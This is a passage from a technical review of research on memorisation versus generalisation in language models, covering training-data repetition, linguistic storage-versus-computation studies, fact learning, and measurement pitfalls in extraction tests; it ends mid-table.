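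Today's models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny part of its training data. If the capacity were spread evenly, a 50-token passage would get a tenth of a bit. The passages that such models do reproduce must have received far more than an even share, which can happen when a passage is repeated in the training data.

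A sequence that occurs once in the dataset can still be seen many times in training. Morris and colleagues trained on random sequences for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so in a dataset of 100,000 sequences every sequence had a count of one but about 20,000 exposures. Because every sequence had the same number of exposures, exposures alone did not decide what the models memorised.

Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, found the same transition in language diffusion models, which start from random tokens and replace them over many steps until they form a text. Pham and colleagues replaced some of the tokens in a sentence with random ones and measured how many of the original tokens the model restored. After training on little data, the models restored training sentences perfectly and failed on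 unseen ones. With more data, the restoration rates for training and unseen sentences converged, and larger models needed more data to reach this point. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, reports the same dependence on size for models that generate images. The models were small, and Pham and colleagues note that restoring a damaged sentence differs from producing it from scratch, so the results show when the transition happens but not how much text someone could extract.

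### Repeated data that does harm

Repetition can also reduce a model's general ability, and the most harmful amount of repetition depends on the model's size. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text, but drew a tenth of the training tokens from a small set of repeated documents. Performance on unseen text was worst in a middle range of repetition, and this range shifted with the size of the model. For example, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times lowered the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to that of a model half its size. They suspected that in the middle range the model can only just memorise the repeated text, and uses much of its capacity to do so.

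Some researchers took this as advice against using data more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff and colleagues, then tested training on a whole corpus several times and found that up to about four passes did almost no harm. The difference is that these passes repeat every document equally often.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment of 2022 with modern training budgets, which grow with the size of the model. They kept the repeated share at 10% of the tokens and varied only how concentrated it was, from a large set of documents repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times. The harm again peaked in between. The peak came at about 1,400 repetitions for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one with 344 million, and across six sizes it followed

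*R*_peak ∝ *P*^(−0.96).

A model ten times larger was therefore most vulnerable at about a ninth as many repetitions, close to the tenfold shift in the made-up example at the start of this section. At the number of repetitions where it was most vulnerable, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power.

But Chudnovsky and colleagues did not test whether the models could reproduce the repeated documents, so the peak in harm cannot be read as a threshold for recall. The peaks are also broad, and raising the number of repetitions in this design always shrinks the set of repeated documents. Training sixteen times longer left the peak at about the same number of repetitions, although each repeated document's share of the training data fell to a sixteenth. This counts against the simple capacity picture, because if an item's share of the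 corpus were what mattered, the peak should have moved to a higher count.

The amount of storage does not fit either. At the peak, the repeated documents for the largest model came to about 4.5 million tokens. Storing them at 20 bits per token, more than enough to write out each token in full, would take 90 million bits, about 7% of the 1.2 billion that the model could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. For the smallest model, it would take under 1%. Memorising the repeated text should therefore have left most of the capacity free, unless ordinary language models have much less room for memorised text than models trained on random sequences.

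Chudnovsky and colleagues explain the peak without assuming that the model is full. They found the same peak in linear regression when the regression included only some of the variables that determine the outcome. The missing variables act as noise, which normally averages out over many different examples. Copies of one example all carry the same noise, so they push the estimate in the same wrong direction. A few copies have little effect, and a tiny set copied very many times can be fitted without disturbing much else. Between these extremes, the repeated set is influential but too large to fit without distorting the rest of the estimate. A regression with more variables can absorb a larger set, so the peak shifts with the number of variables.

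## The view that storing an item does not end generalisation

A model could store an item and still keep the general patterns that would have produced it. A rise in recall would then show that the model had gained a second way to produce the item, without showing that it had lost the first. The idea of a threshold usually comes with a different assumption, that a model composes an item from general patterns while it is rare and reproduces it from memory once it is common. Niimi's October paper describes GPT-4.1 this way. Linguists have argued for decades about whether memorised items replace general patterns in people.

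### Computing a word or storing it

English speakers have to remember that the past tense of "go" is "went". They could also remember "walked", but they can build it from "walk" and "-ed" instead. Linguists call the two options storage and computation. In the words-and-rules theory of the psychologist Steven Pinker, people store irregular forms and compute regular ones, since one rule takes less memory than thousands of past tenses, though they may also store a few very common regular forms. In usage-based theories, people store whatever they meet often, regular or not, and rules are generalisations over the stored examples. The linguist Joan Bybee (1999) takes this view, citing experiments and sound changes as evidence that people store regular forms too.

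Alegre and Gordon (1999), in *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, looked for the frequency at which people begin to store regular forms such as "walked". They used lexical decision tasks, in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. People answer faster for common words. If they build "walked" from "walk" every time, their speed should depend on the combined frequency of the word's family (walk, walks, walked and walking). If they store "walked", their speed should also depend on the frequency of "walked" itself. The first of the five experiments used 66 regular forms from families of nearly equal frequency, between 99 and 122 per million words. The forms themselves ranged from 0 to 101 per million.

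Across the five experiments, the frequency of a form with an ending affected speed only above about 6 per million. For words without endings, such as "walk", frequency had an effect at every level, so the task was sensitive enough to detect the effect in rare words. The exact threshold is less certain because the frequencies came from a corpus of about a million words, in which a word at the threshold occurs only about six times.

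Alegre and Gordon also explain why earlier studies could not have found a threshold. Those studies compared a group of common forms with a group of rare ones. This comparison can show that the groups differ, but not whether the change between them is abrupt.

A threshold of this kind is compatible with people still computing words they have stored. In the dual-route models that Alegre and Gordon discuss, people start looking up the whole word and building it from its parts at the same time. Lookup is generally faster, but building is faster when the whole word is rare and its parts are common, as with "cleans". Frequency determines which route finishes first, and the other stays intact. Bybee's network model also predicts a threshold, which depends on the number of related forms. A regular verb usually has four forms and a noun two, so a verb form has more competition from related forms and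 should need a higher frequency before its own frequency has an effect.

Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, studied phrases like "bread and butter". English speakers have general preferences about word order in these phrases, such as putting the shorter word first, and apply them even to pairs they have never met, like "bishops and seamstresses". They also have direct experience of common pairs. Both orders use the same words and mean the same thing, so comparing them separates experience of the language from knowledge of the world. Morgan and Levy estimated the general preferences with a statistical model and direct experience from corpus counts, then asked people to choose between orders and timed their reading. General preferences influenced how people read new pairs, while direct experience mostly determined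 how they read very common ones.

One proposal is that the more often people encounter a phrase, the more their response to it relies on direct experience rather than general knowledge. This trade-off applies to each phrase separately, so a person who has learned "bread and butter" as a unit can still put a new pair of words in a natural order.

### "Up" in frequent phrases

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, looked for the same shift inside language models. They followed an earlier experiment in which people listened for "up" and responded as soon as they heard it. Listeners were faster when "up" came in a moderately common phrase than in a rare one, but slower again in very common phrases. One explanation is that people store a very common phrase such as "pick up" as a unit, which makes its parts harder to notice.

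Language models have no reaction times to measure, so Houghton and colleagues examined the model's vector for the token "up". They took 1,000 sentences in which "up" is an ordinary preposition and trained a simple classifier to distinguish its vector from those of the other words. They then gave the classifier the vector for "up" in phrases made of a verb and "up". A lower score means that "up" in that phrase looks less like the ordinary preposition. They argue that if the model builds every phrase from its parts, the score should not depend on how common the phrase is.

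They tested OLMo-3 7B on 4,081 different phrases, and tested three smaller models, trained on 150 million tokens, on 1,039. Houghton and colleagues quote an estimate that the average college student has encountered 350 million words, more than twice as many. (For 350 million words, Alegre and Gordon's threshold of 6 per million would be about 2,100 encounters.) The table shows how much the score in each model's final layer changes when the logarithm of the phrase's frequency, or its predictability (how often "up" follows that verb), increases by one standard deviation.

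| Model | Score for an average phrase | Change with frequency | Change with predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 8.25 | −1.00 | −2.72 |
| 125 million parameters | 7.13 | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| 350 million parameters | 6.46 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 8.21 | −0.74 | −0.14 |

Frequency lowered the score in every model, but the fall is small relative to the score. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the token is the preposition "up", so 8.25 means odds of about 3,800 to 1. For a phrase two standard deviations more frequent than average, the OLMo-3 score is 6.25, or about 500 to 1. The odds fall to about 2 to 1 only when the phrase is also two standard deviations more predictable. The scores may be high partly because the token is the same in every phrase. Even so, the vector for "up" in a common phrase has moved away from the general one but keeps what the two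 have in common.

The score could also fall with frequency because of differences in meaning. Common phrases may be more likely to have drifted from the literal sense, as in "give up", where "up" has little to do with direction. The score would then fall whether or not the model has stored the phrase. To address this, Houghton and colleagues trained a second classifier whose examples also included 1,000 different words that contain the letters "up", such as "cup" and "puppy", so it had to detect the letters whatever they meant. Its score still fell with frequency in all four models. Predictability had no effect in the smallest model, a negative effect in the 350-million model and OLMo-3, and a positive effect in the 1.3-billion model.

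The second experiment weakens the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out. The preposition still made up half of the positive examples, so a shift in meaning could still lower the score.

Houghton and colleagues repeated the test on Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. Its encoder turns sound into vectors, and its decoder turns the vectors into text. Speakers tend to shorten words in common phrases, so they controlled for how long each "up" lasted. In the decoder's final layer, the score fell with both frequency and predictability. In the encoder's final layer, it rose slightly with frequency, though the effect was uncertain. The decoder received the correct transcript as input, so the clear result comes from the part of Whisper that works most like a text model.

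None of this tests for a threshold. Houghton and colleagues modelled the final-layer score as a linear function of the logarithm of frequency, and the fitted line would slope downwards even if the score dropped suddenly. A straight line also could not have shown the turn in the listeners' reaction times. Houghton and colleagues also fitted smooth curves across frequency and layers, which can bend but tend to blur a sudden change. They describe the change as progressive, with storage at one end of a continuum. The results are compatible with that, but they would look much the same if the vectors changed abruptly at some frequency. The test set also left out phrases that occur fewer than 20 times in the corpus.

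### Item, class and the remainder

If storing and computing are ends of a continuum, one vector should contain both general and item-specific information. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the two directly, using words that can belong to either of two classes. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or a verb. They averaged a model's vectors for each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

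*M*(*i*, *c*) = *μ* + *α*(*i*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*i*, *c*)

Here *μ* is the overall average, the item part *α* is what the uses of "walk" have in common, and the class part *β* is what verbs have in common. The interaction *γ* is the remainder, which is specific to "walk" as a verb.

Suppose each vector were a single number, with "walk" at 1 as a noun and 7 as a verb, and "play" at 5 as a noun and 7 as a verb. The overall average is 5. "Walk" averages 4, so its item part is −1, and the verbs average 7, so their class part is 2. Adding both parts to the overall average gives 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 7, so the interaction is 1. If "play" were at 5 as a noun and 11 as a verb, both words would be 6 higher as verbs than as nouns, and there would be no interaction.

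Houghton and colleagues applied this to six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. The table gives the size of each part in the final layer as a share of the three parts' total.

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
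| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

All three parts were present in every model. The item and class parts lay in almost separate directions, so removing the class direction from the vectors left more than 99% of the item part. A model can therefore represent both a general notion of "verb" and information about each word. The interaction was almost absent in the first layer and grew with depth. It overlapped with the other two parts but also contained general information of its own. After Houghton and colleagues removed the item and class parts, a classifier could still tell noun uses of a word from verb uses 90–94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

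This interaction may reflect real irregularities, since "walk" as a noun does not mean exactly what "walk" as a verb does. To test whether it also arises for regular forms, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. In some of these languages, the probabilities of the next token depended only on the item, class and context, with nothing specific to a particular combination of item and class. Networks with a nonlinear layer still developed an interaction. In the widest ones it made up a median of 0.6% of the three parts, but it was statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

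Item-specific structure can arise without any irregularity in the data, though the amount was tiny compared with that in the language models. Frequency played no part, because every form in the artificial languages occurred 24 times in each class. The study shows that the representation of one word can contain both general and specific information, but not how the balance between them changes as the word becomes more common.

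### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A network can also learn a rule from some examples while storing others that break it. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed this case mathematically. Each training example is a random vector **x** in *d* dimensions with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples a hidden rule sets the label,

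*y* = sign(**w** · **x**),

where **w** is a fixed vector that the learner never sees. For the remaining share *ε*, the label is a coin toss. These are the "facts", which no pattern can predict. The learner does not know which examples are which. Farné and colleagues measure its errors on new examples of the rule and, separately, on the facts in its training data.

A linear model can't do well on both, because it has only one direction to choose. If it found **w** exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong. More flexible models can succeed. Farné and colleagues studied kernel methods, which label a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training examples. In their analysis, the similarity can take the form

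*K*(*ρ*) = *μ*₁² *ρ* + *μ*⋆² *ρ*²,

where *ρ* is 1 for two identical inputs and about 1/√*d* in size for two unrelated ones. With 10,000 dimensions, unrelated inputs have a *ρ* of about 0.01 and a *ρ*² of about 0.0001. The squared term is therefore negligible unless the model meets the same input again, so it can hold the label of one fact without disturbing the answers to other inputs. The linear term is small for any one example but adds up across thousands of them, and this sum captures the rule.

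The two terms must have the right relative strength. For training that minimises squared error, the best balance is

*μ*⋆² / *μ*₁² = *π* / (2(1 − *ε*)²) − 1,

which is 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 1.45 when 20% are. At this balance the model recalls every fact and makes as few errors on the rule as any kernel method of this type. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, it gets 20.84% of new examples wrong, against 20.08% for the best possible learner. The gap widens as the data grow, but to the same extent for kernels that store the facts and for those that don't, so storage is not the cause.

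Farné and colleagues then trained networks on 6,144 photographs. The labels for cats and dogs followed a rule, while 1,228 photographs of cars had random labels. In a four-layer network, the final classifier that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label. A two-layer network did better than one with random, untrained features, but still had to give up some recall of the car labels to reach its best score on the rule.

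The result shows that a network need not stop generalising in order to memorise, provided that it has enough capacity for both. It is less informative about a threshold for a single item, because every example in the model appears once and the facts and the rule concern different inputs. "Walked" is a harder case, since a speaker can both store it and derive it by rule.

### Repetition that erodes a pattern

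Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) offer evidence on the other side in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They trained three small transformers on an artificial language with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every string has one token from each category. Five of the categories always come in the same order, and the sixth comes at either the beginning or the end, which allows 2 × 10⁶ strings. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly, but nothing about particular strings, would need log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits to encode each one. A model that needs fewer bits for a training string has memorised something about that string. The training data contained half of the possible five-token sequences, and they tested the models on others.

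Early in training, the number of bits needed to encode training strings and unseen strings fell together towards 20.93 in all three models. The models therefore generalised before they memorised, the reverse of the order that Morris and colleagues describe. After that, the smallest model changed little. In the largest, the number of bits fell below 20.93 for training strings and rose for unseen ones, and by the end the model gave almost every training string a higher probability than a typical unseen one. Memorisation had replaced the general pattern the model learned first, and greater capacity made this loss of generalisation worse.

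Wang and colleagues trained their model under unusual conditions. Training ran for a million steps of 128 strings each on the same million strings, so each string appeared about 128 times and each five-token sequence about 2,560 times. Muennighoff and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no harm from about four passes over a large corpus. Wang and colleagues also used none of the common techniques that discourage memorising, and they repeated the whole training set rather than one item in a varied corpus.

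### Repeating a fact and varying its wording

A model might keep its general patterns and still be unable to do much with a fact it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found this problem in models trained from scratch on invented biographies, and varying the wording largely fixed it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, using Qwen3, a family of open models that already have broad knowledge of the world.

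The experiment used invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". The model was fine-tuned on each fact in one of two ways. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 different texts, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions did not appear in training. Some tested recall of the fact itself, while others required applying it, such as working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

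O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer twice. Strict grading accepted only the right conclusion, and lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without applying it. The gap between the scores measures how often the model could recite a fact but not use it. It was 26–28 percentage points after repeated statements and 3–4 points after varied examples. The results were similar for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

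Two controls separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. When O'Neill and colleagues extended the repeated-statement training from 24 steps to 192, the model still recalled the facts well but did not consistently get better at applying them. Training for 192 steps on 24 varied texts, which only restated the fact or asked for it without any example of applying it, reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. The amount of training was the same, so the difference came from the wording.

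Repetition also affected other facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in a row and then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% when it had used varied examples. To find the cause, they taught the model one fact and then ten more, and changed the training method separately for the first fact and the later ones. The table shows the model's accuracy on the first fact after all eleven had been taught.

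| Training on the first fact | Repeated statements for later facts | Varied examples for later facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the first fact survived depended on how the model learned the later facts, and almost not at all on how it learned the first. Repeating a sentence made other facts inaccessible but did not fully erase them. When a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still retained a median of 69% of the gain in the probability of the original statement. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained a fact from later in the sequence.

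O'Neill and colleagues did not control for how far each method moved the weights. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changes them more than 24 steps on different texts, so varied texts may have done better in the sequence experiments partly because they changed the weights less. Fine-tuning on facts that contradict what the model has learned may also differ from ordinary training. Even with varied examples, accuracy on unrelated mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions dropped from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on twenty facts.

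In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) avoided some of these problems by training very small transformers from scratch. They inserted 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, into random background text from ten templates. The templates could differ in the statistics of the background, in the position of the fact, or in both. Each fact appeared about equally often in all conditions, but the number of templates it appeared in varied from one to nine. They then tested whether the model could complete a fact in a template where that fact had never appeared.

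With one or two templates per fact, the models recalled the facts almost perfectly in familiar templates. Having so few templates only slightly delayed recall in new ones if the fact was in the same position in every template, but if the position differed, recall in new templates failed even with further training. When the background statistics differed between templates, having few templates also made the models worse at learning the general patterns, and their predictions for new combinations got worse as training went on.

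However, facts that appeared in many templates took longer to learn, even in the templates used for training. After about 3,000 steps, models with an intermediate number of templates did best, and models with the most templates overtook those with few only later. At a fixed number of exposures, a fact in many wordings may therefore look less well learned than one in a single wording, although it will be more useful in the end.

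In these experiments, lack of variety limited generalisation more than repetition did. Repeating the same text more often did not make a fact more usable, but varying the wording did, without extra training. Repetition did damage when the repeated material stayed the same, as in the low-variety runs of Behnia and colleagues and the long training runs of Wang and colleagues. Experiments with varied facts show no sign that frequent repetition makes a model use a fact less flexibly.

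Outside the laboratory, frequency is hard to separate from variety. A fact that occurs 1,000 times in a web corpus usually appears in hundreds of wordings, whereas a software licence may appear 1,000 times in the same wording. A model trained on both could learn to answer questions about the fact but only to recite the licence. Curves of factual recall against frequency therefore partly measure the effect of variety. An apparent threshold in such a curve could be the point at which a fact has appeared in enough different contexts, rather than the point at which the model starts to memorise it.

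## How to tell a real threshold from an effect of the measurement

Variety in wording can make a frequency curve appear to have a threshold. The way researchers measure the curve can also create a false threshold or smooth out a real one. Problems can arise at every stage, including counting copies, scoring the output, choosing controls, fitting a curve and deciding which items to test.

### Counting copies

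Researchers can count an item in an open corpus with a search index such as infini-gram, which finds every exact occurrence of a token sequence in trillions of tokens of text. The count is a lower bound because the search misses near-copies. *Merlin* (2026), a study of duplicate text in prompts, estimates that a near-copy had about 0.8 of the effect of an exact copy in the experiments of Shilov and colleagues. At that rate, 100 exact copies and 500 near-copies of a passage would have about the same effect as 500 exact copies.

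A constant error in the counts only shifts the curve sideways, but errors that vary from item to item make it wider. Suppose that a model reproduces every passage with at least 200 true copies and no others, which is a perfect step, and that true counts typically differ from measured ones by a factor *f* in either direction (the logarithm of their ratio follows a normal distribution with standard deviation log *f*). The share of passages reproduced then rises from 10% to 90% over an *f*^2.56-fold range of measured counts. That range is sixfold if *f* is 2, 17-fold if *f* is 3, and about 370-fold if *f* is 10.

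A gradual rise against a rough count, such as citations, is weak evidence against a threshold, because random errors in the count can make a sharp transition look gradual. A narrow rise is better evidence for a threshold, because these errors can't make a transition narrower.

The number of copies in the training files can also differ greatly from the number of exposures. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied models that forecast series such as daily rainfall. The training files of one family, Chronos, include certain rain-gauge records, but training draws random excerpts from them. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a record appeared in about 1.2 excerpts, not counting blends with other series, but that any particular stretch of 576 days appeared whole only about 0.0018 times. A text document can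 similarly be split when it runs over the end of a training sequence. Wei and colleagues avoided this by keeping each inserted text within a single sequence.

### How exact match produces a jump

A model passes a 50-token extraction test only if it gets all 50 tokens right. If it gives each correct token a probability *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of passing is *p*^50. Suppose the error rate per token is 1/*n* after *n* copies. The chance of passing is then 0.5% after 10 copies (*p* = 0.9), about 60% after 100 (*p* = 0.99) and 95% after 1,000 (*p* = 0.999).

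| Copies | Chance of each token | Chance of a 10-token ending | Chance of a 50-token ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

The score for a 50-token ending is almost zero up to 10 copies and then climbs quickly, although the model improves at a steady rate. The midpoint of the curve is at about 73 copies for a 50-token ending and 15 for a 10-token one, so a "threshold" read from such a curve depends on the length of the ending tested.

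However, exact match cannot explain every steep curve. In this example, the score rises from 10% to 90% over about a 20-fold increase in copies, whichever ending is used. If the error rate falls as *n*^(−*a*), this increase, the transition width, is about 22^(1/*a*). Noor and colleagues found a width of about 4 in fine-tuned models, which requires *a* to be about 2.2, so that errors fall about 170-fold for each tenfold increase in copies. The steepness in those models must come from rapid learning as well as from the scoring rule.

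The criticism of exact match comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), whose paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* is about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They tested GPT-3 models on adding four-digit numbers. Performance jumped at a certain model size when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens of the same answers needed changing. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the grading of multiple-choice answers as right or wrong.

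They also showed that small test sets can make a low score look like zero. The same can happen when measuring memorisation of passages with few copies in the training data. If a model reproduces 0.5% of passages that have 10 copies, a test of 100 such passages will find none reproduced about 60% of the time. Memorisation then seems to begin at some higher number of copies.

### How the criticism has fared

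Later work has confirmed part of the criticism. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on multiple-choice questions at many stages of training, scored by accuracy and by two continuous measures based on the answers' probabilities. All three improved abruptly once the model's loss on its training task fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped simultaneously during the training of a small model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

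Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that jumps can also come from the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained hundreds of small models on an addition task, changing only the seed between models of the same size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add numbers longer than those in training and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest token loss in each answer.

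Their second experiment varied the share of relevant data, which is closer to frequency. They reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers. With 10%, some produced valid answers while others stayed near zero, and the losses also fell into two groups. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or higher. Each model either learned the format or didn't, but more models learned it as the proportion of questions rose. A single training run would therefore give a poor estimate of where the change occurs.

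These studies concern skills, and most of them vary the size of the model or the length of training, so they show only that real jumps are possible. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that the curve can't show whether a jump is real, and that researchers should look for a change in the model's internal mechanism. To support the claim that a model switches from composing to reproducing, researchers would have to show that the model produces the same item in different ways below and above the threshold.

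### Probabilistic and near-verbatim scoring

Greedy decoding also creates a jump, because the output for a passage is either right or wrong even if the probability of the passage has risen slowly.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Given a passage from the novel, Llama 1 13B produced the right continuation under greedy decoding, except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. It therefore failed the exact-match test. But the model gave the exact continuation a probability of 0.143, so sampling would produce it about once in seven attempts.

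Probabilistic extraction uses this probability as the score. The software runs the model once over the passage and multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens, without generating any text. Near-verbatim scoring sums the probabilities of all continuations that differ from the original by at most a few tokens. In the *Gatsby* example, the version with the ellipsis adds 0.148 and another variant adds 0.067, which brings the total to at least 0.358. There are too many variants to check them all, so Cooper and colleagues search for the most likely ones, which gives a lower bound. For OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable with exact wording and 2.57% with near-verbatim wording.

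These shares depend on a cut-off, since Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable if its probability is at least 0.001. For a 50-token passage, this requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In the made-up example above, a passage reaches the cut-off at about 8 copies, but the chance of reproducing it in one attempt reaches 50% only at 73 copies. A cut-off turns a continuous score back into a yes or no and removes its benefit, so any such share should be reported with the average log-probability per token.

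The length of the test can change which of two models seems to memorise more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two models with 3 billion parameters trained on the same books. One learned to predict text from left to right, and the other learned to fill in a missing middle from the text on both sides. At high repetition, the fill-in-the-middle model reproduced more short passages than the left-to-right model. The number of repetitions at which it overtook the left-to-right model rose as the test grew from 20 tokens to 50. The position of the test also mattered, because both models recalled the opening of a repeated excerpt much better than passages chosen at random from it.

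### Matched controls

A high score can mean that the model has memorised a text or that the text is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. An earlier test for memorisation was to search for a prompt that made a model produce a given sentence. The search succeeded on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It also succeeded for a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

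Their remedy is to set the cut-off from texts that the model cannot have memorised:

1. Choose the candidates, the texts to test.
2. Collect *N* matched controls, making sure that the training data contains no near-copies of them either.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, with the same model, prompts and decoding.
4. Decide how often the test may wrongly call an unseen text memorised. Call this rate α.
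5. Rank the control scores from highest to lowest and take the one in position *K* = ⌊α(*N* + 1)⌋ as the cut-off.
6. Call a candidate memorised only if its score is above the cut-off.

With 5,000 controls and α set to 0.1%, *K* is 5, so a candidate must beat the fifth-highest control score. If an unseen candidate comes from the same source as the controls, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of passing is at most 5 in 5,001.

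Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which are in the model's training corpus, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or 50.

| Length of ending | Reproduced, in the training data | Reproduced, absent from it |
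|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model reproduced 10-token endings that were absent from its training data about 24% as often as trained ones, so prediction alone would account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction at that length. At 50 tokens, only one control looked like a false positive, and the model had seen that text. Cooper and colleagues then used probabilities instead of greedy matches and allowed about one false positive in 1,000. The 10-token endings and their controls both had much higher raw scores than their 50-token counterparts. After subtracting the false positives, 1.06% of the 10-token endings counted as memorised, compared with 2.64% of the 50-token ones.

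In a frequency curve, each frequency group needs its own controls, as predictable as the group's texts to a model trained on neither the texts nor the controls. Much-repeated text tends to be easy to predict, so if researchers compare all the groups with the same controls, part of the rise with frequency may be a rise in predictability.

Newer text can also be a poor control because it may be easier or harder to predict than older text. Yang and colleagues rejected rainfall records from after the models' release because they were easier to forecast than older ones. This difference in difficulty was about twice the difference between gauges in the training data and similar gauges outside it. Simple statistics of the records, computed without any model, were enough to distinguish the two periods. The same check would take little compute for text.

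### The prior-aware metric

For many texts no good controls exist. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a continuation after its own prefix with its average probability after other prefixes. For a prefix *p* and a continuation *s*, the score is

*P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*).

*P*(*s*) is estimated by giving the model 5,000 random passages from its training data as prompts and averaging the probability of *s* after each. After "The murder was committed by", a model may well predict "John Doe", but it also gives that name a fair probability after other prompts, so the ratio between the two probabilities is modest. "Saginaw Bay", after a phrase about a river that flows into it, scored 2.9. "Autonomie Club", after "misguided members of the", scored 3,358.

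A sequence counts as memorised only if *P*(*s* | *p*) is high enough for extraction and the ratio is above a cut-off, which Tiwari and colleagues set from text that models predict easily. In the largest models of the open OPT and LLaMA families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The highest figure was for names four tokens long. Even among 50-token endings of passages that occur only once in The Pile, about 40% failed.

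Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against a more direct measure, the difference in a passage's probability between a model trained on the passage and one trained without it. This measure requires training a new model for every passage, so they tested only 50 passages on a model with 124 million parameters. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, which is high enough to rank passages but not to set a cut-off. Unlike the matched comparison, the ratio also has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

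Repeating a passage raises the probability of its ending after its own prefix, but it can also raise the probability of that ending after unrelated prefixes. The metric, which is the ratio of these two probabilities, then grows more slowly or stops growing while the model continues to memorise. Tiwari and colleagues give this as a likely reason why their ratio flattens for the most strongly memorised passages. The same flattening could look like a saturation point on a curve of the ratio against frequency.

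### Fitting the curve

A frequency threshold implies a curve of a particular shape, so it has to be tested against other shapes. Four are worth comparing, with *x* = log₁₀ *n*.

| Shape | Score at frequency *n* | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
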